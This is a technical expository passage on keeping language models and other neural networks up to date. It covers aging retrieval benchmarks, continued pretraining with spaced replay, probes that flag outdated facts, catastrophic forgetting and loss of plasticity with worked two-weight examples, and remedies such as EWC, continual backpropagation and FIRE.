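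The search program is often a neural network too. In a common design, it turns the question and each document into vectors and selects the documents whose vectors best match the question's. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, warn that the matches can get worse without any visible error as language and facts change, because the network that produces the vectors does not change after training.

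Benchmarks for retrieval can also age, since documents move and disappear. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Still Fresh?* with 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models. They compared the technical documents available in October 2024 with those available a year later. Over that year, LangChain's own collection shrank by two thirds, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. But the later documents still supported 639 of the 640 key facts needed for the answers, and this support often came from the documentation of related projects.

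Most of the 14 search methods scored slightly lower on the newer documents. Keyword search had the largest percentage drop on one measure of ranking quality (18%, from 0.228 to 0.187). It has no trained weights, so changes in the documents must account for at least some of the decline. The order of the methods changed little, and only one of the 91 pairs swapped places when the methods were ranked by the share of relevant documents among the first 50 results.

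The benchmark stayed useful because Kuissi and colleagues reassessed which documents were relevant. The old list of correct documents would have missed those that had moved. The researchers kept the questions from 2024, so the experiment does not show how well an old retriever handles questions with new words.

### Continued pretraining

A developer can update the model's weights by continuing to train it on the new text. Lazaridou and colleagues took a few update steps on each batch of new documents as it arrived. On news, overall perplexity improved only from 22.45 to 22.17, but on the new words it fell from 110 to 66. On scientific abstracts, overall perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, better than the control. Updating only the bias terms, fewer than 0.1% of the parameters, worked nearly as well as updating all of them. But the updated model became worse at predicting older text, an example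 of catastrophic forgetting.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, measured this forgetting in a newer model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained it on sentences that Wikipedia's editors had added or changed between November 2023 and January 2024. The model's perplexity on a separate set of older facts rose from 2,112 to 6,209.

The usual protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Atreya and colleagues add a timetable borrowed from SuperMemo, a program for learning with flashcards. Each time a passage comes up, its perplexity gives it a recall score $q$, from 0 for 5,000 or more to 5 for less than 50. A score below 3 brings the passage back at the next training step. With higher scores, it returns after one step, then after six, and then after the previous interval multiplied by an ease factor. This factor starts at 2.5 and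 changes at every review by

$$\Delta(q) = 0.1 - (5-q)\,\big(0.08 + 0.02\,(5-q)\big).$$

A passage that always scores 5 has an ease factor of 2.8 at its third review, so the next intervals are 17 and 50 steps. For a passage that always scores 3, the intervals are 13 and 26 steps. The timetable covers both old and new passages, and old ones take up at most 20% of each batch. Random replay in the table uses the same proportion but selects passages at random.

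| Training of Llama 3.2 | Older Wikipedia facts (%) | Older and newer facts combined (%) | School mathematics (%) | Hard reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after release | 50.2 | 45.0 | 77.6 | 53.9 |
| New text only | 43.0 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 44.3 |
| Random replay | 46.2 | 43.0 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Spaced review | 51.6 | 47.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |

Spaced review also held perplexity on the separate set of older facts to 2,785, about 30% above the original instead of nearly three times as high. It took 15% longer than training on new text alone.

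The collapse in mathematics under random replay is surprising, and Atreya and colleagues do not know its cause. They trained each version only once, so the collapse could be an accident of one run. The test scores may also reflect more than knowledge. On four-option questions about older facts, a smaller model's score fell from 54.3% to 11.7% after training on new text. Forgetting facts cannot by itself explain a score so far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have partly lost the ability to answer in the required form, which could also explain the low mathematics scores.

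Continued pretraining does not always do such damage. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on six open models with one to eight billion parameters, each trained further on web crawls from after its cutoff. Five of the six improved even on facts from before the cutoff. Each new crawl repeats many pages from earlier ones, whereas the Wikipedia experiment used only new and altered sentences. Training on six billion tokens of curated text worked as well as training on 40 billion from a broader selection.

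*TiC-LM* (2025), which covers 114 successive crawls, reports a less favourable result. Models trained only on new crawls became much worse at predicting the older ones, and replay was essential to prevent this. The two results may be compatible, because a model can recall older facts while becoming worse at predicting the style and topics of older pages.

Developers can also use the dates of texts during the original training. Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained models with six billion parameters on web crawls in chronological order. On questions tied to particular dates, these models had more up-to-date facts than models trained on shuffled text. Another design, *TiMoE* (2025), trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, on text from each period. A question with a date activates only the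 experts trained on text up to that date. Adding an expert for a new period leaves what the older ones learned intact, but the model grows with every update.

### Detecting outdated facts

Retrieval and retraining would be easier to target if a model could flag facts that may be out of date, but its confidence is a poor guide. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models with 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. The models' confidence was lower on average for outdated answers than for correct ones, but 31% of the outdated answers had higher confidence than the typical correct answer.

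Elbadry and colleagues therefore looked for a signal in the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They trained a probe, a logistic regression like the Epic sepsis model, to predict from the activations at the start of the answer whether the fact has changed since the language model's cutoff. Training the probe does not change the language model.

The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores an outdated fact above a current one, ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across the six models. Existing methods, based on a model's uncertainty or on internal signs of correctness, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe could raise its score by using the year in the question, since facts are more likely to have changed by later years. To limit this effect, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested probes only on questions about years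 after the cutoff, which lowered AUROC by 0.07 on average. They also tested each probe on facts absent from its training.

As a further check, Elbadry and colleagues compared models with different cutoffs. They selected facts that had changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's, and gave both models the same prompts. In seven such pairs, the probe for the older model gave the higher score between 97.5% and 99.8% of the time. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the models and their probes. One comparison probably included facts the probes had trained on, because it used 985 prompts, or 28% of the dataset, and only a fifth of the facts were held out from training. This would make the scores look better separated.

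A frozen model cannot learn about changes that happen after its cutoff, so the result also does not mean that the activations contain information about the change itself. They might reflect how long someone had held a post by the cutoff, or how far the date in the question is past the cutoff. Both can differ between models given the same prompt, and both help predict whether a fact has changed. A probe that relies on such clues would miss an unexpected resignation soon after the cutoff.

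The models seem to make little use of the signal. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a direction in the activations associated with outdated answers, none of 300 answers from Llama 2 changed, and fewer than 10% changed in two other models. Software outside the model can still use the probe's score to trigger document searches. Elbadry and colleagues report that this was about as accurate as triggering searches by uncertainty, with less retrieval. The method requires access to the model's activations, and the developer must first train the probe on facts already known to have changed.

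## Networks that keep training on changing data

Continuing to train a network as new data arrive can cause catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. Catastrophic forgetting occurred when training on recent Wikipedia edits made Llama 3.2 worse at recalling older facts. Loss of plasticity means that a network becomes slow to learn anything new after a long series of changes in the data. A network can have either problem without the other. For example, it may still do well on every old task but learn a new one more slowly than an untrained network would.

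### How a second task overwrites the first

Take a model with two weights and the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. Weights of 0 and 2 solve both tasks. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

$$(\text{output} - \text{answer}) \times (x_1, x_2).$$

Starting from zero, training on task A raises both weights equally until they reach (1, 1), which gives the right answer of 2. The developer then trains on task B alone. Its gradient is $(w_1, 0)$, so with a learning rate of 0.5 each step halves the first weight and leaves the second at 1. The output for task A falls from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches 1 as the weights approach (0, 1), the solution for task B. Weights of (0, 2) would solve both tasks, but the loss for task B contains no term for task A, so training on B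 doesn't raise the second weight to compensate.

Shuffling the training data prevents this by alternating between the tasks. From (1, 1), a step on B gives (0.5, 1), and a step on A adds 0.25 to each weight, giving (0.75, 1.25). Each pair of steps restores the right answer for A and cuts the first weight by a quarter. After ten pairs, the weights are about 0.06 and 1.94, close to the weights that solve both tasks.

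Training without shuffling the examples can fail even within one dataset. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026) trained networks to recognize hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. The hand is at rest for most of such a recording. When the training examples came in recorded order, the networks learned to give the same answer every time, much as Tent can collapse to one class on a sorted stream. Accuracy late in training was between 27% and 45% whether or not the network carried its memory from one example to the next, so the order of the examples was the main cause.

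Training in sequence does not cause forgetting if the data do not conflict. If task B had the input (2, 2) and the answer 4, the weights learned on task A would already solve it. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports a real case with three manufacturing batches of the same kind of battery cell. Forgetting did not occur, and training on all three batches together worked better than training on them in turn with a method designed to prevent forgetting.

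### Learning that slows over thousands of tasks

Dohare and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of plasticity loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They turned ImageNet into a long sequence of small tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses. The network was trained on one pair, tested on new images of the same two classes, and then trained on the next pair starting from its current weights. Because the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have scored about the same throughout.

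In a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because each test covered only the classes the network had just trained on. In another experiment, the researchers added new image classes a few at a time and kept all the earlier images in the training data. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end it did worse. The performance of a simulated four-legged robot also declined when it had to keep learning to walk as the friction of the ground changed.

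Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. For every hidden unit $i$, the program keeps a running average of the unit's usefulness,

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}| ,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer, and $\eta$ is slightly below one. A unit that usually outputs 2 and has outgoing weights with a total size of 0.5 scores 1. A unit with the same weights that usually outputs 0.01 scores 0.005.

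At regular intervals, the program resets the unit with the lowest score. It draws new random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the network's output. Zero outgoing weights also give the new unit a score of zero, so the program protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful. Resets are rare; if each step replaces one unit in 100,000, a layer of 512 units has one reset about every 200 steps. With this small change, the network kept learning new tasks without a decline.

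Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, point out that researchers have measured plasticity in several ways, such as learning speed or final performance. They define it as the share of the loss on a new task that $k$ training steps remove:

$$\mathcal{G}^{(k)} = \frac{L(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)]}{L(\theta)} .$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the loss before the steps and $L(\theta_k)$ the loss after them. The gain is 75% whether the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 or from 0.4 to 0.1. A network that can't learn the task has a gain of zero. The gain measures only the ability to reduce the loss. A network can also lose the ability to generalize, meaning it still fits new training data but does worse on unseen examples than a network trained from scratch.

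### Frozen units and duplicated units

In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) describe two states that gradient descent cannot leave once it has entered them. These states could explain why further training fails to repair a network with low accuracy after many tasks.

The first is a frozen unit. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and outputs $f(z)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for an incoming weight is

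$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \delta\, f'(z)\, x_j ,$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output. Many networks use $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which is flat for negative $z$. Suppose a unit has one input with a weight of 1 and a constant $b$ of −5, and all inputs lie between 0 and 3. Then $z$ is between −5 and −2, the slope $f'(z)$ is always zero, and so is the gradient. The weights stay the same however large the network's errors are. An input above 5 would make the unit respond again, so the proof requires the unit to stay in the flat region for every input the network encounters.

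In the second state, some units are duplicates of each other. Suppose two hidden units both have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the network adds their outputs. For an input of 2, each unit outputs 2, so the total is 4. If the right answer is 2, the error is 2, and the gradient is 4 for each outgoing weight (error × unit output) and 4 for each incoming weight (error × outgoing weight × input). With a learning rate of 0.05, all four weights move to 0.8. The units are still identical, so they receive identical updates at the next step and on any later task, and together they can compute only what one unit could.

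Joudaki and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the individual weights within a group of duplicated units may differ as long as certain sums of weights are equal. Momentum and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, don't help, because they compute each update from past gradients, which are also identical. Joudaki and colleagues say that weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, could break some of the symmetries. It would not separate the two units in the example, because their equal weights would shrink equally.

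To test the theory, they trained a network, widened it by copying its units, and trained the wider network further. Under ordinary gradient descent the copies stayed identical, but random disturbances separated them. In small dense networks, adding noise only 1% as large as the gradient to a single step was enough to start the separation. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during each step, also separated the copies, because one can change while the other is off. Vision transformers also left the trap after a small disturbance, but did not move far from it.

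Joudaki and colleagues also argue that ordinary training drives networks towards these states. Training on a fixed task tends to compress a layer's features into a few independent directions, which helps the network generalize. But this compression also makes units redundant, which hinders the network when the task changes.

Continual backpropagation seems better suited to fixing frozen units than duplicated ones. A frozen unit that always outputs zero has a score of zero, so the program soon replaces it. Two duplicated units can both have high scores, because their outputs and outgoing weights are large, even though one of them is redundant. New random units elsewhere in the layer can still make up for the lost variety.

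Researchers often judge a network's plasticity by the share of units that are active, or by the rank of its features, which is the number of independent directions they span. Wang and colleagues prove that high rank does not guarantee plasticity. In a simple version of their argument, a layer responds differently to each of 98 inputs out of 100 but gives zero for the last two, and its rank is 98 out of a possible 100. In the new task, the target outputs are +1 for one of those two inputs, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, and the output weights start at zero. The output weights get no gradient, because the network's output is already correct for the 98 inputs and the other two activate no units. The hidden weights get no gradient either, because the output weights are zero. Gradient descent therefore cannot change the network's weights, while a wide enough random network would very probably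 remove most of the loss in one step.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is artificial, but it shows that such measures ignore the answers the new task requires. They propose instead multiplying the strength of the gradient on the new task by its consistency across batches. On two of the tests that Dohare and colleagues had used, this measure was more reliable than the older ones at ranking saved versions of a network by their ability to learn. It needs labelled examples from the new task, though on one test 0.1% of the validation data was enough for an accurate ranking.

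### Abrupt and gradual change

In most tests of plasticity, an unrelated task begins as soon as the previous one ends. For each new task, Dohare and colleagues switched to a new pair of ImageNet classes in one test and shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits into a new random order in another. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, ask how much of the loss of plasticity comes from such abrupt changes. Their example of gradual change is the word "sick", which has come to mean "cool" while keeping its older meaning. A language model would encounter both meanings for years.

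Liu and Mou inserted intermediate stages between tasks in three ways:

- If the images stay the same and only the labels change, the old label fades into uncertainty before the new one appears. With ten classes, a quarter of the way through the transition, the target is 55% for the old class and 5% for each of the others. Halfway, it is 10% for every class. Three quarters of the way through, the new class has 55%.
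- If the order of the pixels changes, the program averages the old and new versions of each image, with a growing weight on the new one.
- If the examples of the two tasks do not correspond, the program mixes the datasets. With 1,000 examples, a stage 30% of the way through contains 700 old examples and 300 new ones.

In four tests, two with images and two with text, networks kept their plasticity for much longer when the tasks changed gradually than when they changed abruptly. The severity of the loss depended strongly on how abrupt the changes were, both for the ability to fit new data and for the ability to generalize.

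Their explanation treats the loss as a landscape over the possible weights, where training has brought the network to the bottom of a valley. Suppose the valley extends 1 unit to either side of its lowest point. If a new task moves the valley by 5 units at once, the old weights lie outside it, and training may move them into a worse valley nearby. If the valley moves by 0.5 units ten times, with training after each move, the weights stay inside it and follow its lowest point.

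Liu and Mou prove this for small enough changes, but they assume that each change only slightly stretches or rotates the loss landscape. This leaves the minimum loss unchanged, so their proof assumes that the new task has an equally good solution near the old one, which may not be true of real tasks.

The earlier benchmarks show that networks can lose plasticity, but these results make it hard to predict from them how quickly a deployed network will do so. A network that receives slowly changing data may keep learning for much longer than a test with thousands of unrelated tasks suggests. Liu and Mou recommend that future benchmarks explicitly vary how abruptly the data changes. The earlier tests remain relevant where changes are sudden, as when a robot moves to a new environment or a pandemic changes a hospital's patients within weeks. In those cases a developer can phase in the new task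 artificially, though mixing the datasets requires keeping the old data and delays full adaptation.

Abrupt changes in the data also can't be the only cause of plasticity loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models on a multilingual dataset that did not change over time and periodically measured how well they learned a separate task. The models still lost plasticity, though the decline began later in a model with 27 million parameters than in one with 5 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment does not show whether or when the decline would begin in a model thousands of times larger. The average size of the weights did not fully explain the loss.

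### Protecting the old tasks

Remedies for forgetting either bring back old data or restrict how the weights may change. The two-weight model shows how these remedies differ. Each method in the table starts from the weights learned on task A and then trains on task B.

| Method | Final weights | Output for A (right answer 2) | Output for B (right answer 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on B alone | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
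| Replay of A during training on B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Updates only in the direction (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Replay, including the spaced review tried on Llama 3.2, partly restores the effect of shuffling, but it requires storage and additional training. *ContinualDrive* (2026) measured the additional training for self-driving car planners updated on seven groups of traffic situations in turn. Replay increased the number of training examples processed by 19% in two of the group orders tested and by 24% in a third.

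How well replay works also depends on which examples the memory keeps. If the memory has a fixed size and new examples keep replacing old ones, those from the earliest period gradually disappear. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) found that this made an ordinary replay memory less effective over time.

Some organizations may not keep old data, because of its volume or for privacy. García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay*, replace the raw data with prototypes, which are representative points for different ranges of the output. Their program uses the prototypes to generate artificial examples, which it replays. On several benchmark datasets, this reduced forgetting and gave more stable predictions than competing methods.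 The method can only reproduce what the prototypes capture, so it probably loses rare cases first.

Penalties need no old examples during later training. The standard method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight was for the old task and adds a cost for moving it:

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2 .$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the value learned on the old task, $F_i$ its estimated importance, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. In the example, both weights are equally important for task A. With $F_i = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the first weight settles at 0.5, halfway between the value that suits A and the value that suits B, and both tasks have an error of 0.5. The second weight stays at 1, although raising it would solve the problem. The penalty is calculated separately for each weight, so it does not reflect that an increase in one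 can make up for a decrease in the other.

A larger $\lambda$ protects task A better but worsens performance on task B, and finding a good value takes many trials. The archive for *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) contains 635 tuning runs for five reported settings, across several methods and kinds of task. Checking how well a setting preserves performance on the old task also requires some of that task's data, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

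The forecasting study compared the two approaches on weather and air-quality data whose patterns changed over time. Replay balanced old and new knowledge better than EWC and a similar penalty, which did moderately well. Training on new data without protecting old knowledge improved temperature forecasts compared with leaving the model unchanged, but made wind-speed forecasts worse. On some versions of the wind-speed task, the unchanged model was competitive with the updated ones. *ContinualDrive* similarly found that, for one order of the seven traffic groups, none of the updated planners drove better in simulation than the planner already in use, even when trained with replay. A developer should therefore compare every update with the existing model before releasing it.

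Low-rank updates limit how many ways the weights can change. The program learns two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses $W + BA$ instead of adjusting every entry of the weight matrix $W$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 32, $B$ and $A$ together have 49,152 entries, about 8% of the 589,824 in $W$. This saves memory and makes an update easy to store separately or remove.

Training only a few weights doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. In the two-weight model, updates in the directions (1, 0) and (1, −1) each have one adjustable number, but the first ruins task A, while the second leaves the output for task A unchanged because the changes to the two weights cancel. *BISECT* (2026) attaches rank-32 updates to the attention matrices in all 12 blocks of an image network, and for each block it carries forward a matrix of statistics from earlier training sessions. Such statistics can show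 which directions earlier inputs hardly used. New learning in those directions should do the least damage. As tasks accumulate, fewer of these directions remain, so strong protection of old tasks eventually leaves less room for new ones.

### Restoring the ability to learn

Unlike these methods, resets are designed to revive frozen units and separate duplicated ones, but they discard some of what the network has learned. Continual backpropagation preserves more of it by resetting only a few little-used units. Another method, Shrink and Perturb, multiplies all the weights by a number below one and adds random noise. The noise separates duplicated units, but the developer has to choose how much to shrink the weights so that the network regains plasticity without losing too much useful knowledge.

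Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace this choice with a calculation. Before training on new data begins, their method moves each weight matrix $W$ to the nearest matrix $\widetilde W$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length one:

$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \|W - \widetilde W\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde W^{\top}\widetilde W = I .$$

The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to all the entries, so making it small keeps the network close to what it has learned. The condition gives the matrix a property that good random starting weights also have.

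Suppose two units have incoming weights of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), so they are near-duplicates. The nearest matrix that meets the condition gives them weights of (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first unit still has the larger second weight, but the two now respond to quite different inputs.

The exact solution is $\widetilde W = W(W^{\top}W)^{-1/2}$, which is expensive to compute for a large matrix. Han and colleagues approximate it by dividing $W$ by its overall size and then repeating

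$$X \leftarrow 1.5\,X - 0.5\,X X^{\top} X .$$

The step replaces each singular value $s$ of the matrix with $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Values of 4 and 3 become 0.8 and 0.6 after the division, and three repetitions of the step bring them to 1.000 and 0.995. A singular value of exactly zero stays at zero, so the method can separate nearly identical units but needs some noise to separate exactly identical ones.

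Bringing the singular values close to one also helps training signals pass through the network. If every layer halved a signal, only about a thousandth of it would remain after ten layers. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (ICML 2026) uses the same principle to design the architecture and training method, instead of correcting the weights between datasets.

FIRE adds less than 1% to training time. Han and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, a language model with about 100 million parameters, and reinforcement learning for simulated humanoid robots and Atari games. In all three areas it did better than both standard resets and continued training without a reset. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, matrices closer to the required form have fewer inactive units and higher-rank features. Given Wang and colleagues' counterexample, the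 test results are better evidence of plasticity than these proofs.

FIRE assumes that the developer still has the old data and keeps training on them. It changes every weight matrix at once, and the network can use the old data to relearn whatever this disturbs. FIRE therefore supplements replay rather than replacing it. A developer without the old data would have to rely on penalties, restricted updates or stored prototypes, and might find that a full reset erases too much of what the network has learned.

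### Twenty-five product configurations at Bosch

In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. New configurations entered production while earlier ones remained in use, so a model had to learn from the new sensor data without becoming worse at predicting maintenance needs for the old products. The machines produced so much data that storing it all and repeatedly retraining was impractical.

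The study combined continual learning with robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still work reasonably well if the predictions are somewhat wrong. Compared with the baselines, continual learning methods predicted better and reduced indicators related to maintenance costs by more than 40%.

According to its abstract, the study compared continual learning with fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and separate models for each configuration. Separate models cannot forget, because training one for a new product leaves the others unchanged. Continual learning still did better, which suggests that experience with one configuration helped with others.

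The named baselines do not include full retraining, which the abstract describes as often infeasible. The 40% is therefore an advantage over other ways of avoiding full retraining, and doesn't measure how continual learning compares with a model trained on all the data at once. In the battery study, where the old data were available and the batches were alike, training on all the data together was the better choice. Bosch's configurations differ, so the result there could be different. A trial on a few configurations, with a dataset small enough to keep in full, would show how much accuracy, if any, the factory loses by avoiding full retraining.
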